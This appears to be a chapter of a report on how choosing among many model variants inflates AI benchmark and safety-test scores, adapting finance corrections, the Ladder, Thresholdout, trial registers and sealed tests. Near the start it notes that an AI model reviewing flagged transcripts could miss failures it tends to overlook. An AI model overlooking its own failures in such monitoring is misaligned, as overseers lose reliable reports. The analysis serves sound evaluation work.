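Even a realistic test can miss rare behavior. In June 2026 OpenAI described a method that simulates a model's use before release to predict its behavior. *The perilous state of frontier AI* (2026) reports that the predictions were off by a median factor of 1.5, and that the method could not measure behavior rarer than about one in 200,000 messages. ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users when GPT-4o was released, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*. If each user sent one message a week, behavior at that rate would occur 2,500 times a week.

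Choosing the candidate with the lowest predicted rate of misbehavior would make such predictions too optimistic. Suppose a developer used a method this accurate to compare ten equally safe candidates, and the errors were independent and followed a bell curve on a logarithmic scale. The lowest predicted rate would typically be about 40% of the true rate.

Developers can also overlook failures that have already occurred. Anthropic found three of its four security incidents by searching about 141,000 test transcripts, but the search missed a set of transcripts that contained the fourth. Anthropic then scanned about 481 million transcripts and had Claude review the 9.2 million that the scan flagged. The larger search found the same four incidents and no others of similar or greater severity. This makes it less likely that Anthropic missed a similar incident, but the search could still have missed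 any kind of failure that Claude tends to overlook.

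## Which finance tools carry over to leaderboards and safety tests

Most of finance's corrections for selection luck work on AI test scores if the developer has kept every variant's results. They suit leaderboards better than safety tests because serious failures are often rare, and a handful of failures in 1,000 prompts provides little statistical evidence. The corrections don't fix a flaw in the metric in either setting.

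| Tool | Leaderboards | Safety tests |
|---|---|---|
| Luck threshold from the deflated Sharpe ratio | Works for similar variants, if sampling error replaces the spread of scores | Works for common failures; rare ones need exact probabilities |
| Minimum backtest length | Works as a minimum number of questions, which few benchmarks reach | Sound, but the numbers become impractical for rare failures |
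| Probability of backtest overfitting | Works for one developer's variants; uninformative about a whole public ranking | Breaks down when many variants have no failures |
| Reality Check and other joint resampling tests | The best fit, if every candidate's marks are available | Work for common failures, but not for a winner with none |
| Sharpe ratio haircut | Usable if the number of variants is known | A corrected upper limit on the failure rate is more useful |
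| Hurdle of 3.0 | A simple standard for claiming a record, though few leads would meet it | No useful equivalent |

### A luck threshold for 40 checkpoints

Suppose a developer tests 40 checkpoints on 1,000 harmful prompts. The checkpoints average 30 failures each, and the best has 19. If all 40 are equally safe, the number of failures has a standard deviation of √(1,000 × 0.03 × 0.97), or 5.4. The best of 40 independent trials should have about 18 failures, which is 2.16 standard deviations below the average. If the checkpoints' errors are so similar that they amount to eight independent trials, the best should have about 22 failures by luck alone.

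If the checkpoints' errors are independent, 19 failures is therefore no evidence that the best checkpoint is safer than the rest. An effective number of eight corresponds to a correlation of about 0.57 between the checkpoints' errors. With that correlation, if every checkpoint's true average is 30 failures, the best of 40 would have 19 or fewer about a quarter of the time. This is largely because an easy set of prompts lowers all the counts together. But the 40 checkpoints averaged 30 failures here, so the prompts were probably not unusually easy, and the chance falls to roughly one in 20. The result is weak evidence at most, and the developer can't judge how weak without measuring the correlation.

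Pass-or-fail marks don't need Bailey and López de Prado's correction for returns that don't follow a bell curve, because the exact distribution of the marks is known. For 40 independent checkpoints, the exact calculation gives an expected 19.0 failures for the best one, slightly more than the 18.3 from the bell curve.

The bell curve becomes much less accurate when failures are rarer. *The Ladder* (Blum and Hardt, 2015) makes the same point about contest scores, where the approximation works only if error rates are not too close to zero. If the 40 checkpoints average three failures per 1,000 prompts, the formula predicts −0.7 failures for the best one. But each checkpoint actually has a 5% chance of no failures, so the chance that at least one of the 40 gets a perfect score is 87%.

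A developer can calculate an upper limit on the selected model's failure rate. For a single model with no failures in 1,000 prompts, the 95% upper limit is 0.3%. If that model was chosen as the best of 40 checkpoints, a Bonferroni correction raises the limit to 0.67%. The corrected limit is valid however similar the checkpoints are.

#### Real differences in the spread

The deflated Sharpe ratio's threshold depends on the spread of scores across trials, which is due entirely to luck only if no strategy has any skill. Checkpoints usually differ somewhat in safety, so a threshold based on the spread of their scores is too strict.

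Suppose the 40 failure counts have a standard deviation of 8 instead of 5.4, and the best checkpoint has 14 failures. A threshold based on the full spread is 12.7, so the checkpoint doesn't pass. But sampling error accounts for only 29 of the variance of 64, and on fresh prompts this checkpoint should average about 21 failures, which is much better than 30. With a threshold based on sampling error alone, which would be 18.3, the checkpoint would pass.

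The mistake would be larger on a public leaderboard, where weak and strong models appear together. If the scores of 173 entries had a standard deviation of 15 points, the leader would have to be about 40 points above the average to pass. Using sampling error instead, which is calculated from the number of questions and the pass rate, avoids this problem. It also means that adding near copies of a mediocre variant can't lower the threshold, because the copies change the spread of scores but not the sampling error.

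Gençay notes that a threshold common to all candidates doesn't change their ranking, only whether the best one is accepted. So a developer who has to release one of the 40 checkpoints should still pick the one with 19 failures, but shouldn't advertise a failure rate of 1.9%.

### From years of data to numbers of questions

The minimum backtest length becomes a minimum test size under the planning rule of Xu and colleagues. For 50 equally good, independent variants that average 80%, the standard deviation of a single mark is 0.4 and the expected maximum is 2.25 standard deviations. Keeping the expected inflation below half a percentage point therefore takes

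(2.25 × 0.4 / 0.005)² ≈ 32,000 questions

If the variants' errors have a correlation of 0.7, only 30% of the error variance affects the choice, and about 10,000 questions are enough. MMLU has 14,042 questions, which would be enough in this second case but not in the first. SWE-bench Verified has 500, which is far too few in either case.

Unlike investors, who can't produce another 20 years of market history, benchmark designers can write more questions. But scoring 50 variants on 32,000 questions takes 1.6 million answers. Choosing a variant on 500 questions and then scoring only the winner on 6,400 new ones takes about 31,000. Selection doesn't inflate the new score, which has a standard error of half a point. However, 500 questions are less likely than 32,000 to identify a good variant.

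For safety tests, a margin in percentage points can be misleading, since half a point is a large error if the true failure rate is 1%. Suppose a developer compares 20 equally safe, independent variants and wants the winner's failure rate to be understated by no more than a tenth. The test must be long enough for each variant to fail about 350 times, whatever the failure rate. At a rate of 2%, that takes about 17,000 prompts. At one in 10,000, it takes 3.5 million, and a person or an automated grader has to judge every answer correctly.

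### Splitting a test to see whether the winner repeats

To estimate the probability of overfitting for a test, a developer can make a table with a row for each question and a column for each variant. As with trading returns, the developer then chooses the best variant on half of the rows, checks where it ranks on the other half, and repeats this for many splits. Bailey and colleagues point out that a user who cares about probabilities below one in ten needs many more than ten variants, because with only a few, the winner's rank can take only a few values.

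The probability of overfitting is most useful when the variants are similar in quality. On a leaderboard with 173 entries of widely varying quality, the winner on one half of the test data will almost never fall below the median on the other half, even if luck decides which of the top five comes first. The probability would be near zero, and readers might wrongly conclude that first place was secure.

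Bailey and colleagues also use the same splits to calculate other statistics that transfer better. They measure how far the winner's performance falls from the first half to the second, and how often it makes a loss on the second half. For a developer, a loss would be a new variant that does worse than the model already in use. They also compare the winner's results across splits with a randomly picked strategy's. If the chosen checkpoints do no better than random ones on the second halves, the developer has gained nothing by testing them.

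#### Which questions belong together

In finance, each block contains consecutive days, which keeps short-term patterns intact. Test questions have no such order, but many are related. Several programming tasks may come from one project, and an evaluator may write 20 versions of the same harmful request. If a random split puts versions of one request in both halves, a model variant that happens to refuse that request will do well on both, and the top-scoring variant will look more reliable than it is. Related questions should therefore stay in the same block.

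The right unit for splitting the data also depends on what the developer wants to predict. Splitting by question estimates how a variant will do on new questions about the same subjects, while splitting by subject estimates how it will do on different subjects. Yang and Chen's correlations of 0.46 and 0.92 for the same family of models came from a similar choice.

Related prompts can also lower the luck threshold. Suppose the 1,000 harmful prompts in the checkpoint example are 20 versions each of 50 requests, and a checkpoint's results on any two versions of the same request have a correlation of only 0.1. The variance of the failure count is then 2.9 times as large, and the threshold falls from about 18 failures to about 10. If the best checkpoint had 19 failures, that would be worse than the result expected from luck alone.

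#### Ties and shared flaws

Rare failures cause ties. If each checkpoint fails on 0.3% of prompts, about nine of the 40 will have no failures on a given half of the test, and the method has no good way to choose among them. Grading the severity of bad answers could break some of the ties, if the grades are reliable.

A flaw that affects both halves of the data can lower the estimated probability of overfitting. If an AI judge rewards long answers, the wordiest variant will tend to win on both halves. The low estimate would correctly show that the choice is consistent, but the developer would still have chosen a variant for its length.

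### Resampling every candidate together

Of the finance tools, White's Reality Check and its successors fit benchmarks best. They require every candidate's results on the same dates, and a benchmark similarly gives every model the same questions. When resampling, the evaluator should draw whole groups of related questions, much as financial analysts draw runs of consecutive days.

The main obstacle is missing records. A company can run these tests on its own variants if it logged every one, including those it abandoned early. A leaderboard's operator can run the tests on the public entries but not on a company's private trials.

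Computing time is a smaller concern. Pav (2019) warns in *Conditional inference on the asset with maximum Sharpe ratio* that the Reality Check is impractical for hundreds or thousands of assets. But a table for 40 checkpoints and 1,000 prompts has only 40,000 marks, and a computer can quickly resample it thousands of times.

Pav proposes a faster method that corrects for the winner having been chosen for its score. It works for any scores with roughly normal errors, so it also suits test results. If the errors are independent, the p-value is the chance that an average checkpoint would do at least as well as the winner, divided by the chance that it would do at least as well as the runner-up. In the example, the winner had 19 failures, and an average checkpoint has a 2.1% chance of 19 or fewer and a 4.8% chance of 21 or fewer. If the runner-up had 21 failures, the p-value would be 2.1/4.8,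 or 44%. If it had 25, the p-value would be 12%.

The closer the runner-up's score is to the winner's, the more likely the winner is just the luckiest of several similar checkpoints. In Pav's simulations, the method gave about the right number of false alarms. It rarely detected a good strategy when all the strategies were similar, but usually did when a single one stood out. It can also produce a confidence interval for the winner's true quality, which would help a developer more than a verdict on significance alone.

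Resampling doesn't work when a checkpoint has no failures. Every sample drawn from its 1,000 successes also has none, so the method estimates a failure rate of zero with no uncertainty. The exact upper limit of 0.67% from the earlier example is a better guide.

#### Haircuts and fixed hurdles

Harvey and Liu's haircut can be calculated from just the number of tests and the strength of the winning result. Suppose a model leads a rival by 2.5 standard errors and its developer tried 27 variants. After a Bonferroni correction, the lead is about as convincing as a lead of 0.96 standard errors with only one variant tried, so the haircut is about 60%. As in finance, the haircut measures the strength of the evidence and does not forecast later results.

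A leaderboard could also adapt the hurdle of 3.0 by recognizing a record only if it beats the old one by three standard errors. On the first version of the Open LLM Leaderboard, at most three of the 394 leads between neighboring models would have qualified. This rule would prevent most false records, but it would also leave many real improvements unrecognized until several had accumulated. For safety tests, there is no similar count of the field's past trials to base a hurdle on.

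### What happens after the choice

An investor eventually learns from a strategy's live returns whether its backtest overstated its performance, but this can take years. If a strategy has a Sharpe ratio of 1.20 in its backtest and a true ratio of 0.31, like the median bank product, the expected gap takes about five years of live trading to reach two standard errors.

Even in finance, live results are a poor check on rare losses. A fund that sells insurance against market crashes earns a small, steady profit until a crash comes. If the chance of a crash is 5% each year, the fund has a 60% chance of getting through its first ten years without one, and its record will then look excellent.

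Many safety failures are like those crashes, but they may also go unnoticed. A fund's losses appear in its account, whereas a developer may never hear that a model gave one user dangerous advice. Developers also replace models often, so they may withdraw a model before its rare failures appear. If a single failure could be catastrophic, waiting to see whether it happens is not an acceptable test.

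AI developers can test a model before release on as many new questions as evaluators write, while investors have to wait for new prices to test a trading strategy. This makes fresh testing easier and faster in AI than in finance, at least for failures that an evaluator can imagine and reproduce.

### The Ladder and the reusable holdout

Finance's corrections mostly assume that an analyst could have listed the variants in advance. But developers often use one variant's score to decide what to try next. Dwork, Feldman and colleagues (2015) give hyperparameter tuning as a prominent example in *Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse*. They say that correcting for many tests is easy if all the candidates are known and were chosen without using the test data, but that such corrections do not apply once earlier results guide the search.

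Computer scientists have therefore tried to limit what a developer can learn from each score. According to *The Generic Holdout*, the number of questions a data set of *n* examples can support grows exponentially with *n* if the analyst fixes them in advance, but only in proportion to *n* if earlier answers guide later questions. The reusable holdout, described below, raises that second limit to a number proportional to *n*².

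#### The Ladder

Blum and Hardt designed the Ladder for machine learning contests. The organizer keeps the correct answers secret and handles each submission as follows:

1. Calculate the submission's error rate.
2. If it is lower than the entrant's previous best by more than a set step, publish the new rate, rounded to the nearest step.
3. Otherwise, publish the previous best again.

With a minimum step of one percentage point, an entrant can see at most about 100 new scores, however many submissions they make. In practice they would see far fewer, which leaves little information for an adaptive search to use. Among 1,000 equally good submissions with independent errors, on average only seven or eight would beat all the earlier ones, even without a minimum step.

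Blum and Hardt prove that the published best score is off by at most about (ln(*kn*)/*n*)^(1/3) after *k* submissions on *n* questions, ignoring constant factors. For 1,000 submissions and 50,000 questions, this bound is 7 percentage points, compared with 14 for an ordinary leaderboard under the worst kind of adaptive search. With only 500 questions, as in SWE-bench Verified, the bound is about 30 points, which is too loose to be useful.

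The Ladder did much better than this in an experiment. Blum and Hardt attacked two leaderboards, each based on 4,000 secret labels, by combining random guesses that had scored well. The attack badly inflated the score on the ordinary leaderboard, while the Ladder's error stayed within the range expected from chance without adaptive search.

"The Ladder: A Reliable Leaderboard for Machine Learning Competitions" also replayed 1,785 real submissions to a Kaggle contest on judging the quality of photographs. Using the Ladder barely changed the ranking. In the final top ten, only sixth and eighth place swapped. The contest had little overfitting, so the replay shows that the Ladder did little harm, but not that it was needed.

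Both experiments used a version of the Ladder that sets its own step. It publishes a new score only if the improvement over the previous best is larger than one standard error, calculated from the questions on which the two submissions differ. If two entries on a 500-task benchmark differ on 10% of the tasks, one standard error is 1.4 points. The median record-setting improvement on SWE-bench Verified in 2025 was 0.8 points, so the Ladder would probably have left many of that year's records unpublished.

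*Climbing a shaky ladder* (Hardt, 2017) improved the guarantee by adding random noise to the comparisons and the published scores. For 1,000 submissions and 50,000 questions, the error bound falls from about 7 points to 5, again ignoring constants. Hardt also found an attack that misleads the original Ladder but not the noisy one.

An entrant with several accounts can get around the limit on what each account learns. *Toward a Better Understanding of Leaderboard* (2015) finds that the number of test questions needed for a given accuracy grows in proportion to the number of accounts. Blum and Hardt instead apply the rule to each place on the leaderboard rather than to each team, so a new account gains nothing. This version would be the safer choice where AI companies enter models under codenames.

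The Ladder has two more serious limitations for AI. If a benchmark's answers are public, developers can calculate exact scores on their own computers without the leaderboard. In safety testing, the Ladder would hide worse results, so a developer whose new variant fails twice as often as the last one would see only the old best score. An evaluator could use the Ladder to limit what developers learn during a search, but would have to report the true result before release.

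#### The reusable holdout

The reusable holdout works by comparing two sets of examples. In Dwork, Feldman and colleagues' *Guilt Free Data Reuse*, the analyst can study one set freely but can reach the second only through a program called Thresholdout. For each model the analyst submits, the program does the following:

1. Compare the model's scores on the open set and the hidden set.
2. If they differ by less than a threshold, which includes some random noise, return the score on the open set.
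3. If they differ by more, return the hidden score with noise added, and deduct one from a fixed budget.
4. Stop answering when the budget runs out.

An analyst whose models do equally well on the open and hidden sets learns almost nothing about the hidden set, so they can't overfit to it. Only models that have overfitted to the open set use up the budget.

Dwork and colleagues tested this on data with random labels, where no model's true accuracy can exceed 50%. The training set and the hidden set each had 10,000 examples with 10,000 attributes. The analyst kept the attributes that seemed to predict the label in both sets and combined them into one model. With an ordinary hidden set, the model using 500 attributes appeared to be 63% accurate. Thresholdout prevented this false result. When 20 of the attributes were related to the label, the analyst could still find a good model using Thresholdout.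 The experiment used looser settings than the proof requires, so it supports the method but does not confirm its formal guarantee.

This method would be hard to use with language models, because developers may train on the open questions, deliberately or not. Their models would then score much higher on the open set than on the hidden one, and every submission would use up some of the budget. The program would correctly flag these gaps, but the budget would soon run out and it would stop returning results.

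The threshold is also a problem for safety tests. Dwork and colleagues set it at four percentage points. If a model never fails on the open prompts but fails on 3% of the hidden ones, the difference is within the threshold, so the program would return a failure rate of zero. Lowering the threshold to half a point would require about 64 times as many hidden prompts.

#### Pass or fail

An evaluator can limit feedback more simply by reporting only whether a variant passed. Dwork and colleagues show why short answers help. If only a few sequences of answers were possible, the search could have led to only a few candidates, and an ordinary correction for that many tests is enough.

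Suppose a developer may submit up to 20 variants, is told only "pass" or "fail" after each, and must stop at the first pass. The fifth variant submitted can depend only on the first four having failed, so there are only 20 possible candidates. An evaluator can therefore correct for 20 tests even though the search was adaptive. If the evaluator also reported each variant's number of failures, there would be far more possible histories, and correcting for 20 tests would not be enough.

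For example, an evaluator might want no more than a 5% chance of approving a model that fails on 2% of prompts. With 1,000 prompts and one attempt, the evaluator could allow up to 12 failures. With 20 attempts, the limit should be eight. A much safer model, which fails on 0.5% of prompts, would still pass 93% of the time.

### Trial registers, candidate counts and sealed tests

*A Data Science Solution to the Multiple-Testing Crisis in Financial Research* (2019) argues that the key to correcting for selection is to disclose the results a researcher discarded. Finance's advertising rules do not require this. The US Securities and Exchange Commission's marketing rule, adopted in 2020, requires investment advisers who advertise hypothetical performance, including backtests, to have policies ensuring that it is relevant to the intended audience. They must also explain its calculation, risks and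 limitations. The Commodity Futures Trading Commission requires a standard warning that simulated trading programs benefit from hindsight.

Neither rule explicitly requires an adviser to disclose how many strategies it tried. Investors can't use a general warning to tell whether a strategy was chosen from two or from 2,000. An AI company could likewise print "benchmark scores may not reflect real-world performance" under every chart without helping anyone correct the scores.

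Finance's restriction on audience may be a better model. AI companies put their best scores in launch announcements that anyone can read, while the details of the testing are in long technical documents, if they are published at all. A similar rule for AI would let a company publish a selected score only alongside the facts needed to interpret it.

| What the developer publishes | What a reader can work out |
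|---|---|
| The number of variants and of questions | An upper limit on the average luck in the top score, if earlier scores did not guide the search |
| Also the average and spread of the variants' scores | A rough correction of the winner's score |
| Also every variant's mark on every question | How similar the variants are, and the results of the split and resampling tests |
| The winner's score on a sealed test used once | The winner's expected score on similar questions, without knowing the number of variants |

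For instance, if a developer reports 80% on 500 questions and says it tried 50 variants, a reader can calculate that luck probably added no more than about four points on average. If the variants' errors had a correlation of 0.7, the figure would be at most 2.2 points.

Voluntary disclosure could put honest companies at a disadvantage. If one company reports that it tried 50 variants and its rival reports nothing, readers may trust the rival's score more. Bailey and colleagues suggest that journal editors and investors could require anyone who submits a backtest to include an estimate of the probability of overfitting. Leaderboard operators have similar power over AI companies because they can refuse to list a model.

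#### What a register should record

A register works best if the evaluation software records each trial automatically, because people forget trials and disagree about which ones count. In Gençay's trading searches, the log was detailed enough to replay every decision exactly, and trials with no recorded score still counted towards the total. Gençay also fixed the rules and settings before the first run, and agreed in advance that finding no measurable benefit would be an acceptable result.

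For AI tests, a useful entry would include:

- the exact version of the model, with its prompt and settings
- its mark on every question
- whether earlier scores on the same test influenced how the developer made it
- whether the developer considered releasing it

Before starting a safety test, the developer should also record the pass mark and the maximum number of attempts. The register would then show whether a model passed on its first attempt or its eleventh.

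A register can't record trials that take place elsewhere. A company can test hundreds of variants on its own copy of a public benchmark and register only the last. This is a smaller problem when the evaluator holds the only copy of the questions, because every trial must go through the evaluator. But a company could still build a close imitation of the test and use it to select variants in private.

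#### One use of a sealed test

A sealed final test avoids most of these difficulties. The developer chooses one variant using any data except the test questions, and the evaluator then scores that variant once on those questions. The evaluator doesn't have to correct the score for how many variants were discarded, how similar they were, or how earlier scores influenced the choice.

A sealed test still needs enough prompts to detect a real difference. In the checkpoint example, suppose the winner's true failure rate is 1.9%, against an average of 3%. A sealed test with 1,000 prompts would have only about a 65% chance of showing, at the usual 5% significance level, that the winner is safer than average. With 3,000 prompts, the chance would be about 99%.

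Unlike financial analysts, who already know roughly how past markets behaved, AI evaluators can write their questions after the developer has fixed the final version of the model. But if the model runs on the developer's servers, the test sends every question to the developer. The evaluator must then either get the developer to agree not to keep the questions or replace them after each use.

If the model fails and the developer adjusts it and tries again, the evaluator should apply the stricter pass mark for repeated attempts or write new questions. New questions won't help if the sealed test has the same flaw as the test used for selection. A developer who used an AI judge to choose a checkpoint should have human experts mark at least some of the sealed answers. A safety test should include prompts that look as much like ordinary use as possible.
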